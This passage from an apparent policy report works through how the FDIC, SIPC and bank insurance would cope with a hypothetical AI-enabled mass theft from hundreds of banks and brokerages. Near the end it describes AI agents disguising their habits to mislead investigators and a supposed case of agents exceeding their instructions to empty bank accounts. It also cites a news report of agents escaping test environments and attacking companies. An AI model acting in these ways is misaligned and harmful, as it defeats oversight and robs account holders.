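Banks also have less capacity to absorb losses than their accounts suggest. When interest rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose market value, but a bank that plans to keep a bond usually doesn't have to deduct the drop from its regulatory capital. These unrealized losses rose from $326.7 billion at the end of June 2026 to $486 billion in the third quarter, as the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from 4.44 to 5.29 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield* (2026). The $486 billion is nearly a fifth of all bank capital.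 The industry's profit fell to $84.8 billion in the same quarter, according to Haberler's *ABD'de bankaların net kârı 2026'nın üçüncü çeyreğinde 84,8 milyar dolara geriledi* (2026).

Unrealized losses do no harm as long as the bank can hold its bonds until they mature. A bank that has to sell bonds to meet withdrawals takes the loss immediately, and if the bank fails, the FDIC takes it. For an average bank with $1 billion of assets, the unrealized loss would be about $18 million. If that bank lost $60 million to thieves, its reported capital would fall from $100 million to $40 million, and to about $22 million if it had to sell all its bonds.

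The figure probably exaggerates the danger to small banks. Bank of America alone had more than $109 billion of these losses, and JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had almost $55 billion between them, so three of the largest banks account for about a third of the total. The industry's losses were also higher in the third quarter of 2023, at $684 billion. EconoTimes reported that the FDIC still described capital and liquidity as strong, and that the number of problem banks had fallen to 39.

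### Charging the banks that were just robbed

After a mass theft, the FDIC would refill its insurance fund by charging the surviving banks, including those that had just been robbed. People often object for this reason to using an industry fund to pay for a disaster that hits many banks at once, and they are partly right.

To recover $79 billion in one special assessment, the FDIC would have to charge about 0.33 percent of the assessment base. The $1 billion bank that lost $60 million to thieves and survived with $40 million of capital would owe about $3 million. Paying it would lower the bank's capital from 4.3 percent of assets to just under 4 percent, and regulators would then classify it as undercapitalized. Its regular premium would probably rise too, because the FDIC charges weaker banks more.

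Small robbed banks would pay very little of the total. Even if all 400 survived, with $1 billion of assets each, they would hold only about 1.5 percent of the industry's assets. Most of the money would come from the largest banks, so the FDIC could exempt the robbed banks at almost no cost to the fund. It could also spread the charge over several years, since the restoration plan allows up to eight. At the 2025 rate, regular assessments would take more than six years to bring in $79 billion.

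The big banks would object that they were paying for other banks' bad software. This would be a reasonable objection, though the big banks would also have gained many of the deposits that customers moved out of the small banks.

### The 2009 shortfall

The fund has already fallen below zero, and no insured depositor lost money. These are its balances during and after the financial crisis.

| Date | Balance | Reserve ratio |
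|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | $52.4 billion | 1.22% |
| End of 2008 | $17.3 billion | 0.36% |
| End of 2009 | −$20.9 billion | −0.39% |
| End of 2010 | −$7.4 billion | −0.12% |
| End of 2011 | $11.8 billion | 0.17% |
| September 2018 | $100.2 billion | 1.36% |

The FDIC could keep paying because it still had about $66 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2009. Its balance was negative because it had subtracted the $44 billion it had set aside for expected failures.

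In 2009 the FDIC raised money mainly from banks. It collected a special assessment of about $5.5 billion, then ordered banks to prepay more than three years of premiums by the end of December, which raised about $45.7 billion. It could exempt banks that the prepayment would have endangered. It had also considered borrowing from healthy banks. Congress raised the FDIC's credit line at the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion that year, and allowed up to $500 billion until the end of 2010, but the FDIC never drew on it because officials preferred to get the money from the industry.

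The balance turned positive again in mid-2011. Higher premiums accounted for much of the recovery, and some expected failures cost less than the FDIC had feared. In 2010 Congress raised the minimum ratio from 1.15 to 1.35 percent and required the FDIC to shield banks with less than $10 billion of assets from the cost of the increase. Larger banks paid a surcharge from 2016, and the ratio passed the new minimum in 2018.

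The episode suggests that the industry can refill the fund, but it is weaker evidence that it could do so after a mass theft. The FDIC had watched the troubled banks for months, and it closed them over several years. It asked for the prepayment in the autumn, when most banks had plenty of cash. After a mass theft, it would have to ask in the same weeks that small banks were trying to conserve cash. The largest banks could probably prepay easily, since they would be receiving deposits from other banks.

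### Credit unions

Credit unions have a separate fund, the National Credit Union Share Insurance Fund, run by the National Credit Union Administration. It also covers up to $250,000 per member. In 2025 it held about $23 billion against about $1.8 trillion in insured savings, and its Treasury credit line is $6 billion. Most of the fund consists of deposits from credit unions, each of which puts in 1 percent of its insured savings and counts the deposit as an asset. If the fund lost heavily, every credit union would have to write down its deposit and then top it up, so a theft from some credit unions would reduce the capital of all of them. That began to happen in 2009, when several large wholesale credit unions failed, and Congress created a temporary fund to spread the cost over several years. If a tenth of the consumer loss in the test case fell on credit unions, their share would be $6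 billion, or about a quarter of the insurance fund, though the robbed credit unions' own capital would absorb some of it first.

### Closing hundreds of banks at once

Even with enough money, the FDIC might not have enough staff. It had 5,592 authorized positions in 2025, according to Gentry, but left some vacant because of a hiring freeze and workforce cuts. The division that handles failed banks spent 29 percent less than its budget because few banks were failing. At the end of the year, the FDIC was still winding up 44 earlier failures.

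The FDIC normally closes a bank on a Friday evening and sends in a team to check the records, work out who is insured and reopen the branches on Monday under another bank's name. Suppose a small bank needs 50 people for the weekend. Closing 400 banks at once would then take 20,000 people, more than three times the FDIC's entire authorized staff. If it could spare 1,000 trained people, it could close 20 banks a weekend and would need 20 weekends to close all 400. The busiest day of the last crisis was October 30, 2009, when regulators closed nine banks, all with the same owner, and a single buyer took them over.

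The FDIC grew from about 4,500 employees at the end of 2007 to more than 8,000 three years later, many of them on temporary contracts. Hiring at that pace was enough to handle 157 bank failures in 2010 but would be much too slow for 400 in a month. Regulators could postpone closing banks that still had cash, but not those that had run out.

The FDIC might have more trouble finding buyers for failed banks than finding staff. Normally, nearby banks compete for a failed bank's deposits. After a mass theft, some of those banks would have been robbed too, and the others might refuse to connect their systems to a bank whose software had just let thieves in.

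If no one would buy the failed banks, the FDIC could set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls, and run it for two years or longer. One bridge bank can take over the deposits of many failed banks, which would save a lot of legal work. It would still need software to run the accounts of 400 banks, and the obvious supplier would be the vendor that the thieves had hacked.

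## SIPC and brokerage accounts

The FDIC doesn't insure brokerage accounts, so its fund would not cover the $15 billion stolen from them in the test case. The nearest equivalent for investors is SIPC, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 1970 after hundreds of brokerages merged or closed in two years and some couldn't pay their customers. Nearly every brokerage registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must belong to SIPC and help pay for it.

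SIPC protects customers when a member brokerage has failed and customers' cash or securities are missing. A theft by itself meets only the second condition. Part 1 of the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on SIPC says that SIPC can't intervene while a brokerage "is still viable", and that it has no access to the firm's records. So a robbed customer's first claim is on the brokerage, and SIPC protects the customer only if the theft causes the brokerage to fail.

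### What counts as a failure

Under the *Securities Investor Protection Act of 1970*, SIPC can ask a federal court to put a member into liquidation if the firm has failed to meet its obligations to customers, or is in danger of doing so. SIPC must also show one of four further things:

- The firm is insolvent or can't pay its debts on time.
- It is already in receivership or a similar proceeding.
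- It has broken the rules on financial soundness or on the use of customers' securities.
- It can't do the calculations that would show whether it complies with those rules.

A theft could easily give SIPC grounds to ask a court to liquidate a brokerage, even if the firm's assets still exceeded its debts. A brokerage that has lost a large part of its customers' shares probably no longer complies with the rules on holding them, and one whose records the attackers have altered may not be able to do the calculations needed to show that it complies. The court normally hears SIPC's request three business days after it is filed.

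SIPC covers missing assets only if a SIPC member held them. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that SIPC didn't have to cover the victims of Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. They had bought certificates of deposit from Stanford's bank in Antigua through a SIPC member, but the member had never held their money.

Many brokerages sweep customers' spare cash into accounts at banks, where SIPC doesn't protect it and the FDIC pays only if the bank fails. If thieves used a brokerage's software to pull $50,000 of a customer's cash out of a healthy bank, and the brokerage then failed, it's possible that neither SIPC nor the FDIC would pay. The customer's best argument for SIPC coverage would be that the cash had passed back through the brokerage on its way to the thieves.

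Many small brokerages take orders but leave customers' assets with a larger "clearing" firm, so a small brokerage can fail without SIPC having to act. However, a flaw at one clearing firm could expose the customers of dozens of brokerages.

### If the brokerage survives

Most well-known brokerages promise to cover 100 percent of losses from unauthorized activity, but they define "unauthorized" differently, according to MDF Law's *Brokerage Account Hacked*. Kiplinger's *What You Should Know About Brokerage Account Fraud Protection* advises customers to contact the firm immediately and warns that it may ask for a notarized affidavit or a police report. A customer who has shared a password with an adviser or an account-tracking website may have more trouble getting reimbursed if thieves steal it from there. The same would presumably apply to a password given to an AI agent.

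In the test case the thieves come in through the brokerage's own software, so few customers would have trouble meeting these conditions. The bigger worry is whether the firm could afford to keep its promise. Brokerages made $115 billion before tax in 2025, up 34 percent from 2024, as Salinger (2026) reported in *How good was 2025 for brokerages?*. At that rate, the whole industry would earn the stolen $15 billion in about seven weeks. But if five brokerages lost $3 billion each, their ability to cover the loss would depend on their size. The largest firms earn more than $3 billion in a year, while an average firm, with a pretax profit of roughly $37 million, would need about 80 years to earn that much.

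Customers also have some legal rights that don't depend on the guarantee. Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, if a brokerage transfers securities it holds for a customer on an order that neither the customer nor the customer's agent gave, it must generally restore them or pay damages. This right is fairly strong, but it has no fixed deadlines like Regulation E's.

Regulation E covers only some brokerage accounts and transactions. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.3 Coverage*, it exempts orders to buy or sell securities but not debit card withdrawals of cash from a securities account. The rule also covers ACH transfers and excludes most wires. It doesn't cover individual retirement accounts (IRAs), because it treats them as held in trust.

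Suppose thieves sell $40,000 of a customer's shares and send the proceeds away by ACH. Regulation E exempts the sale, but the brokerage probably owes the customer $40,000 for the transfer. Regulation E doesn't require provisional credit for accounts subject to the Federal Reserve's rules on lending by brokerages, which include ordinary brokerage accounts, so the firm can usually take up to 45 days to investigate without paying anything. If the shares have risen 10 percent by then, buying them back costs $44,000, and Regulation E doesn't cover the extra $4,000. If the thieves wire the money instead, or take it from an IRA, Regulation E doesn't apply.

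A customer whose brokerage refuses to pay usually has to go to arbitration, because most account agreements require it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerages on the industry's behalf, runs the hearings. Customers have up to six years to file. Cases often take a year or more. Arbitrators rarely have to explain their decisions, and courts seldom overturn them.

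SEC and FINRA rules also require brokerages to protect customers' assets. A brokerage must keep securities that customers have fully paid for separate from its own, and must put customers' spare cash, after certain deductions, in a special reserve account at a bank. It must also have written procedures for protecting customers' data and for checking instructions to move money. A breach of these rules can lead to a fine and would help a customer in arbitration, but the rules don't entitle anyone to a refund. Keeping assets separate protects customers well from the brokerage's creditors, but it doesn't stop a thief who controls the brokerage's systems.

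### Why customers should complain in writing

Under Regulation E, a customer can start a claim with a phone call, and the bank then has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer. When a brokerage fails, the customer has to prove that a trade was unauthorized, and the SEC warns that a written complaint is usually the only proof that the customer objected. A customer who does nothing may "ratify" the trade, or accept it after the fact. SIPC gives similar advice and adds that customers may have to prove that the firm's records of their accounts are wrong.

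This matters most when thieves trade in an account without withdrawing anything, as they did to many customers in Japan in 2025. Say thieves sell a customer's $30,000 index fund and buy an obscure stock that soon falls to $2,000. The customer doesn't complain, and the brokerage fails a month later. Its records show that the customer owns the obscure stock, so the trustee may hand over that stock. The customer would then lose $28,000, because SIPC doesn't cover falls in value.

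In 2001 the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that trustees had denied a large number of claims in several recent SIPC liquidations. Critics thought SIPC and the trustees read the law too rigidly, and unauthorized trading was one of the two types of claim that drew the most complaints.

Customers in the test case would have better evidence than most. A trustee who found the same strange trades in thousands of accounts on the same weekend would find it hard to insist on a letter from each customer. It would still be wise for customers to email a complaint on Monday, especially if the attackers had altered the records. SIPC's *How The Claims Process Works* asks customers to attach a copy of any complaint to their claim.

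### How a liquidation works

The 1970 act and the second part of the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* set out roughly the following steps if the brokerage fails.

1. The court appoints a trustee, whom SIPC chooses. The trustee publishes a notice and mails it to everyone who had an open account in the past year.
2. The trustee tries to move customers' accounts in bulk to another brokerage. This doesn't need the customers' consent, and they may have access again within a week. SIPC can promise to cover any assets that turn out to be missing from the accounts, which makes other firms more willing to take them.
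3. Customers file claims. The court usually sets a first deadline of 30 or 60 days. Customers who meet it get their securities back if the trustee has them or can buy them in a fair and orderly market. Later claimants may get cash instead. With very narrow exceptions, a customer who hasn't filed within six months gets nothing.
4. The trustee returns any shares registered in a customer's own name. Everything else that the firm holds for customers goes into one pool, including the shares that it holds in its own name on their behalf, which is how most people own shares. Each customer gets the same percentage of what the firm owes them, valued on the day that SIPC went to court.
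5. SIPC advances money to fill the gap, up to $500,000 per customer. No more than $250,000 of that can be for missing cash.
6. If the customer is still short, the rest becomes an unsecured claim on the brokerage's own assets, alongside its other creditors.

A trustee can transfer accounts to another brokerage quickly when no assets are missing. After Lehman Brothers' brokerage went into liquidation in September 2008, the trustee moved more than 110,000 accounts, holding about $92 billion, within weeks. A transfer would probably take longer after a mass theft, because the trustee would first have to work out what was missing. Other brokerages would also want to know that taking the accounts wouldn't expose their own systems to the same flaw.

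Customers can't trade while they wait. If the market fell by 10 percent during a month's delay, a customer with $200,000 of shares would get all of them back, but they would be worth $180,000, and nobody would compensate the customer for the loss.

### The limits

The $500,000 limit applies separately to each legal form of ownership. A married couple can have $500,000 of protection on each spouse's own account and another $500,000 on a joint account. IRAs have their own limits. Some brokerages also buy private "excess SIPC" insurance, which pays once a customer has used up SIPC's protection. These policies usually cap the total payout for the whole firm, so they may not help much if a large share of the firm's assets is missing.

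Every five years SIPC's board decides whether to raise the cash limit for inflation. It chose to keep the limit at $250,000 for the five years from January 1, 2027, though the SEC's *Notice of Inflation Adjustment Determination* (2026), published in January, put the inflation-adjusted figure at $350,000. The board mainly wanted to match the FDIC's limit, since a higher one might encourage people to keep savings in brokerage accounts where SIPC might not protect them. It also found that few customers would benefit from an increase. Nobody commented on the decision, and the SEC's *Order Approving the Determination of the Board of Directors* (2026) approved it in March. The law does not adjust the $500,000 total limit, which Congress set in 1980, for inflation.

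### An investor with $1.1 million

Suppose a failed brokerage owes a customer $1.1 million of securities, all held in the firm's name. How much the customer gets back depends on how much of all customers' property the trustee can find.

| | Customer property covers 60% | Customer property covers 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's share of the pool | $660,000 | $440,000 |
| Still missing | $440,000 | $660,000 |
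| SIPC's advance | $440,000 | $500,000 |
| Customer's loss | Nothing | $160,000 |

The customer keeps an unsecured claim for the $160,000, which may eventually pay something. If the pool covers more than about 55 percent, this customer recovers everything. If the brokerage had owed the $1.1 million in cash, SIPC could have advanced only $250,000, and the customer would have lost $190,000 even if the pool covered 60 percent.

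SIPC fully covers a customer's loss if the value of the securities the firm owes them, multiplied by the share of customer property that is missing, is $500,000 or less. For example, if a tenth of the firm's customer property is missing, every customer with up to $5 million of securities gets everything back.

Because of the pool, it also makes no difference whose account the thieves emptied, provided the trustee accepts that the withdrawals were unauthorized. If a brokerage owes its customers $20 billion of securities and fails after thieves take $3 billion, the pool covers 85 percent of every claim. A customer whose $2 million account was emptied gets $1.7 million from the pool and $300,000 from SIPC, and loses nothing. A customer with an untouched $10 million account gets $8.5 million from the pool and $500,000 from SIPC, and loses $1 million.

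That may seem harsh on the second customer, but it lets SIPC protect ordinary investors much better than its limits suggest. It is also expensive for SIPC, because a large theft becomes a modest shortfall on each of many accounts. Most of those shortfalls are below the limit, so SIPC pays most of the total.

### SIPC's record

SIPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 330 cases in 55 years. In the completed cases, customers had about 770,400 claims satisfied. Only 355 of those were for more than the limits, and those customers went without a total of $49.7 million. The others, more than 99.9 percent, got back everything the trustees agreed they were owed. These figures exclude the claims that trustees rejected, which were the ones that worried SIPC's critics in 2001, but the record is still very good.

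SIPC's past liquidations are weak evidence of how it would handle a mass theft, because it has rarely had to replace much. Customers have received about $143 billion in those liquidations, of which about $142 billion came from the failed firms. The rules on keeping customers' assets separate had mostly worked, so the assets were still there to return. SIPC's net contribution to customers' accounts over its whole history was $909 million, and a theft of $15 billion would be more than 16 times that amount.

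The best precedent for a large theft is the fraud at Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, which collapsed in December 2008. For years Madoff had sent customers statements showing securities the firm had never bought, and used new customers' money to pay earlier ones. The trustee calculated what each customer was owed by subtracting withdrawals from deposits, ignoring the invented profits. Within ten months of the collapse, SIPC had committed more than half a billion dollars to customers.

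Customers have now received nearly $15.4 billion, including about $850 million from SIPC. Those with accepted claims of up to $1.8 million have recovered everything, and those with larger claims have recovered almost 73 percent. SIPC's $500,000 is enough to cover the remaining 27 percent or so of any claim up to about $1.85 million.

SIPC has advanced about $3.35 billion in the Madoff case, more than in all its other cases combined. About a quarter of that went to customers, and the remaining $2.5 billion paid for the liquidation, including more than a thousand lawsuits to recover money. The lawsuits were worth the expense because most of what customers got back came from recoveries, many of them from investors who had withdrawn more than they had put in.

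A trustee would find it much harder to recover money this way after an AI-enabled theft. Madoff's money had largely gone to people and institutions with names, addresses and assets that a court could reach. The test case counts only unrecovered money, so it already excludes the easy recoveries. A trustee might sue the people whose accounts received the stolen money, but most would have passed it on.

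### SIPC's money against the three thefts

At the end of 2025, SIPC's fund held $5.5 billion in cash and government securities. SIPC can also borrow up to $2.5 billion from the Treasury through the SEC. The SEC must decide that the loan is necessary to protect customers and maintain confidence in the markets, and SIPC must submit a repayment plan. The fund and the full loan would total $8.0 billion, of which SIPC has already set aside about $0.3 billion to finish existing cases.

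The table assumes the worst case, in which every robbed brokerage fails with no money left to contribute and every customer's shortfall is within SIPC's limits.

| | $10 billion variant | $100 billion test case | $1 trillion variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen from brokerage accounts | $1.5 billion | $15 billion | $150 billion |
| Compared with SIPC's $8.0 billion | 19% | 1.9 times | 19 times |
| Left uncovered | Nothing | $7 billion | $142 billion |
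| Time to raise the stolen amount at the 2025 assessment rate | 2.7 years | 27 years | 269 years |
| Time to raise it at the highest legal rate | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |

SIPC could handle the smallest theft from its own fund, without borrowing. Liquidation costs would be extra, but even if they matched those of the Madoff case, the total would be only about $4 billion.

In the $100 billion test case, SIPC would have enough money for only about half of what customers were owed, and it would have to pay the liquidation costs from the same money. The act requires SIPC to advance what customers need, up to the limits, but doesn't seem to set out who should wait if there isn't enough. Customers of the first brokerage to enter liquidation might well recover more than customers of the last.

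SIPC can raise more from its members, but only slowly. In 2025 it charged them 0.15 percent of their net operating revenues, which brought in $558 million. It must charge at least 0.5 percent of gross revenues while it owes money to the Treasury, and it can never charge more than 1 percent. Going above 0.5 percent requires a finding that the higher rate won't seriously harm members or their customers, which would be difficult just after a mass theft. On the 2025 revenue base, 0.5 percent would raise about $1.9 billion a year and 1 percent about $3.7 billion, though the real figures would be somewhat higher because gross revenues are larger than net revenues. SIPC would have to collect $9.5 billion to cover the $7 billion gap and repay the Treasury, which would take about five years at the lower rate.

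If these charges wouldn't repay the loan satisfactorily, the SEC can impose a fee on investors of up to 0.02 percent of the price of the shares they buy. Purchases under $5,000 are exempt, and so are most purchases that brokerages make for themselves. Each $1 trillion of purchases would raise up to $200 million. SIPC can also borrow from private lenders against its future assessments. But while it owes money to the Treasury, it can pledge to those lenders only the portion of its assessments up to 0.25 percent of members' revenues, or about $0.9 billion a year. A bank might lend a few billion dollars against that income, but probably not the whole $7 billion.

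In the $1 trillion variant, SIPC's money would hardly matter. The $150 billion stolen from brokerage accounts is more than the industry's pretax profit for 2025. Customers would depend on what was left in each brokerage's pool, on the firms that could afford to honor their guarantees, and on whatever Congress decided to do.

SIPC has only 37 employees, but this is less of a problem than the FDIC's shortage of staff because SIPC doesn't have to take over a failed firm and reopen it by Monday. The trustees are usually outside lawyers, who can hire accountants and keep on the firm's employees. A few large liquidations at once would be hard but possible. SIPC is out of practice, though, since it opened 138 cases in the 1970s and none between 2020 and 2025.

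### The study of the fund

SIPC has been reviewing whether its fund is big enough. In October 2025 it invited firms to bid for a study, which its bylaws require, and asked for the final report by July 1, 2026. SIPC's *Request for Proposal* (2025) required bidders to estimate how often brokerages would fail and how much the failures would cost, to treat the occasional enormous claim separately from ordinary ones, and to consider bank failures and the collapse of systemically important firms. SIPC didn't list cyber theft among the risks, though its general wording about "historic and perceived risks and threats" could cover it. It mentioned generative AI only as a possible tool for the analysis.

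SIPC doesn't appear to have published the results. On September 17, 2026, its board decided to keep the assessment rate at 0.15 percent from January 1, 2027, according to SIPC (2026). The rate has been the same since 2017. The board may have seen a report that found the fund adequate, and it is adequate judged by SIPC's history. But a model built on 330 past cases would be of very little use for assessing a correlated theft, because SIPC doesn't seem to have had a case in which outsiders robbed several members at once.

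The fund grew by $673 million in 2025. At that pace it would take about 14 years to reach $15 billion.

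## Cyber insurance and bankers' bonds

Private insurance is the only outside money that could reach a robbed bank before it fails. The FDIC and SIPC step in only after a failure, whereas an insurer pays the bank directly, and each dollar it pays replaces a dollar of lost capital.

Banks usually hold two kinds of insurance that matter after a theft. The financial institution bond, also called a fidelity bond or bankers' bond, covers stolen money, and the cyber policy covers most of the other costs of a break-in.

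### Which one pays for stolen deposits

Bankers' bonds are older than cyber insurance. They began as insurance against dishonest employees, and insurers have since added other crimes. Banking Exchange's *109 questions to ask about insurance* (2015) lists embezzlement, funds-transfer fraud, robbery and computer hackers. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for insurers, has a bond form for banks with eighteen insuring agreements, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Financial Institution Bond Banks and Savings Institutions Aggregate Form Insuring Agreements* (2020). A loss must fall under at least one of these agreements to be covered.

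Cyber policies usually exclude stolen money, or cover it only up to a small amount such as $250,000. Any insurance claims for the $85 billion taken from bank accounts in the test case would therefore mostly fall under the bonds. Banks don't have to publish their coverage limits, and the dollar ranges below are rough.

| | Financial institution bond | Cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | Money and securities that thieves take | Investigators, notices to customers, income lost during an outage, lawsuits over leaked data |
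| Common limit for a bank with $1 billion of assets | $5 million to $15 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Common deductible | $50,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $500,000, plus a wait of several hours before lost income counts |
| When it applies | The bank discovers the loss during the policy period | The bank discovers the break-in, or receives the lawsuit, during the policy period |

No federal rule fixes the size of a bank's bond, though the FDIC can require a bank to have one. Credit unions do have a minimum, which is $9 million for a credit union with $1 billion of assets.

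A bank that rents its software would need a policy worded to cover hacks of systems it doesn't host itself. Chubb's *Comprehensive coverage for the digital age* advertises bonds that can cover a hack of systems hosted by a third-party cloud provider. Tokio Marine HCC's *Computer Crime Policy* has an insuring agreement for money that the bank's computer sends out of a customer's commercial account without any employee's involvement. That would suit the business share of the theft, but the bank would need separate cover for its consumer accounts.

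Many bonds also require that the loss "resulted directly from" the crime, and insurers sometimes dispute whether a hack caused the loss directly enough, according to Hunton's *Bankers Bond Insurance*. An insurer might argue that the bank lost money because Regulation E made it refund its customers. That argument looks weak when the thieves sent out the bank's own cash. Insurers have a much stronger case against covering later losses. A bank that had to sell Treasury securities at a discount during the run couldn't expect the bond to cover the difference.

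Under the discovery rule, a bond covers losses that the bank discovers during the policy period, whenever they happened (PropertyCasualty360's *Financial Institution Combination Safe Depository Policy* (2014) describes the same rule in a companion policy). If the thieves had been inside the software since the spring, the bond in force on the weekend of the theft would still cover the loss. Under Standard Form 24, a widely used bond, the bank has 30 days after discovery to notify the insurer and six months to prove the loss. The bond also ends when regulators take over the bank, so managers should send the notice on the Monday after the theft.

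### One bank's claim

Suppose thieves take $100 million from the $1 billion bank from earlier sections, which has $100 million of capital. Its bond has a $2 million deductible and an aggregate limit of $25 million, the most the insurer will pay in one policy period however many thefts there are. Assume that the bank must refund everything stolen and that no exclusion applies.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Who bears it |
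|---|---|---|
| Deductible | $2 million | The bank |
| The next $25 million | $25 million | The insurer |
| Everything above that | $73 million | The bank |
| Total | $100 million | The bank $75 million, the insurer $25 million |

Bonds normally subtract the deductible from the loss, not the limit, so the insurer pays the full $25 million. If a policy subtracted it from the limit instead, the insurer would pay $23 million and the bank $77 million. Any loss that Article 4A left with business customers would reduce the bank's share before the insurer's, because the bank's remaining loss would still be far above the limit.

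Without insurance, the bank would have no capital left. With it, the bank has $25 million, about 2.7 percent of its assets, which leaves it undercapitalized but above the 2 percent takeover level. If it had started with only $60 million of capital, the $75 million loss would have made it insolvent, and the last $15 million would have fallen on the FDIC and perhaps on uninsured depositors.

The timing of insurance payments is a bigger problem than their size. The bank has to credit its consumer customers within ten business days, while the insurer can wait for proof of the loss and then investigate. Accounting rules let a bank count an insurance payment before it arrives only if payment is probable, and they presume it isn't when the insurer disputes the claim. A disputed bond claim could therefore leave the bank with no capital on paper for a year or more, and regulators might close it before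 the dispute was resolved. The FDIC would then take over the claim.

The first theft would use up the limit for the year. Under Standard Form 24, the insurer may reinstate the limit to cover a second theft but doesn't have to (PropertyCasualty360, 2009).

If all 400 robbed banks had the same cover and lost the average amount, the insurers' bill would look like this.

| | $10 billion variant | $100 billion test case | $1 trillion variant |
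|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per bank | $21.25 million | $212.5 million | $2.125 billion |
| Insurers pay per bank | $19.25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Insurers pay in total | $7.7 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of the bank losses | 91% | 12% | 1.2% |

Insurance could cover most of the smallest theft but only a small share of the largest. A $25 million limit is also high for a $1 billion bank. With $10 million limits, insurers would pay $4 billion in all three cases. Brokerages are no better off, since the minimum bond FINRA requires is at most $5 million, even for the largest firms.

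### War and state-backed attacks

These figures hold only if the insurers pay. After a correlated theft they would look hard for exclusions, probably starting with the war exclusion, because North Korea is a plausible thief. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within five days.

Insurers have rewritten the war exclusion in cyber policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting on or after March 31, 2023. The exclusion had to apply at least to attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, published model clauses, and the fourth was the most popular, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023).

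The strictest model clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes every "cyber operation", meaning any attack that a state carries out, directs or controls and that disrupts computer systems or steals or alters information. Theft by ordinary criminals, however large, doesn't meet that definition, but theft by North Korea almost certainly does.

The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), a popular model clause, excludes a peacetime cyber operation only if it has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. Essential services include "financial institutions and associated financial market infrastructure".

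The larger the theft in the test case, the more likely the exclusion is to apply. The insurer would point out that thieves had robbed several hundred financial institutions and started a run. The bank would reply that 400 banks with $1 billion in assets each hold only about 1.5 percent of the industry's total, and that Fedwire never stopped. The bank has the better argument if the theft is $10 billion, and probably if it is $100 billion, but not if it is $1 trillion.

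By 2024 Lloyd's was sorting clauses on state-backed cyber attacks into seven types. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) set out which types Lloyd's members could still use, and the table covers those. The last column is for a hypothetical North Korean theft from an American bank.

| Type | State-backed attacks excluded | Would it exclude the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | Yes |
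| 2 | Attacks in a war, and any that significantly impair a state | Only if the theft significantly impaired the United States |
| 3 | As type 2, except peacetime losses outside the impaired state | The same as type 2, because the bank is inside the country |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but the impairment test requires a state to respond with force, as well as "broad infrastructure impact" | Only if both happened |

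Insurers also write their own cyber war clauses. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) classed one of AIG's as type 3 and a stricter one as type 2. A bank can also buy cover for cyber war itself, and Lloyd's now has a separate category for it.

The model clauses are for cyber policies, though, and banks would claim for the stolen deposits on their bonds. Standard Form 24 has a much older exclusion, for losses due to "military, naval or usurped power, war or insurrection". It has no wording on hackers who work for a government in peacetime, so two lawsuits over similarly old wording are more relevant to the robbed banks than the newer clauses.

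### Merck and Mondelez

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian tax program to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The malware damaged about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers refused, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

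A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a drug company's computers through accounting software was too far removed from military action to qualify. Insurers responsible for about $700 million of the cover were still contesting the claim at that point. They settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

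The food company Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to the same malware. It claimed more than $100 million from Zurich, which relied on nearly identical wording. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018, and the two sides settled in October 2022 during the trial, again on undisclosed terms.

Merck's win helps a bank claiming on its bond. If an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" in peacetime doesn't cover Russian malware, one for "war or insurrection" is unlikely to cover a North Korean theft. But the decision binds only New Jersey's courts, and Mondelez's settlement sets no precedent.

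Neither case helps much with the new cyber clauses. Merck won because the old wording didn't mention cyberattacks. The new clauses name them and don't require insurers to show any military action. The clauses don't define "major detrimental impact", and no court appears to have ruled on what it means.

### Proving who did it

Under the new clauses the insurer still has to prove that a state was behind the attack. The insurer and the policyholder must consider any "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them, which may include a formal accusation by the government of the country where the affected computers are. Proof is hard without such an accusation, as King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"* argued when Lloyd's announced the requirement.

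AI agents make attribution harder. Investigators identify groups partly by their habits, such as the tools they reuse, the hours they work and the mistakes they make. Agents can vary all of these and imitate another group's habits to mislead investigators. Moving the money is harder to disguise, which is one reason investigators have been quick to identify North Korean thefts of cryptocurrency.

The definition is also hard to apply when AI agents go beyond their instructions. Suppose a state-run group tells its agents to collect information from one software vendor, and the agents, without being told to, also empty accounts at 400 banks. An insurer would say the state directed or controlled the theft because the group chose to release the agents. A bank would say that nobody can control what they didn't know about, and it could cite recent events. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber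 insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) described how agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction.

If no state was involved, the war exclusion does not apply, but coverage could still be disputed. Insurers are now asking whether an autonomous system fits their policies' definitions of an attacker, according to BNN Bloomberg. If a bond covers theft by "a person", an insurer could argue that it does not cover theft by AI agents, although someone normally started the agents and someone ended up with the money.

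### Shared software, old software and failing infrastructure

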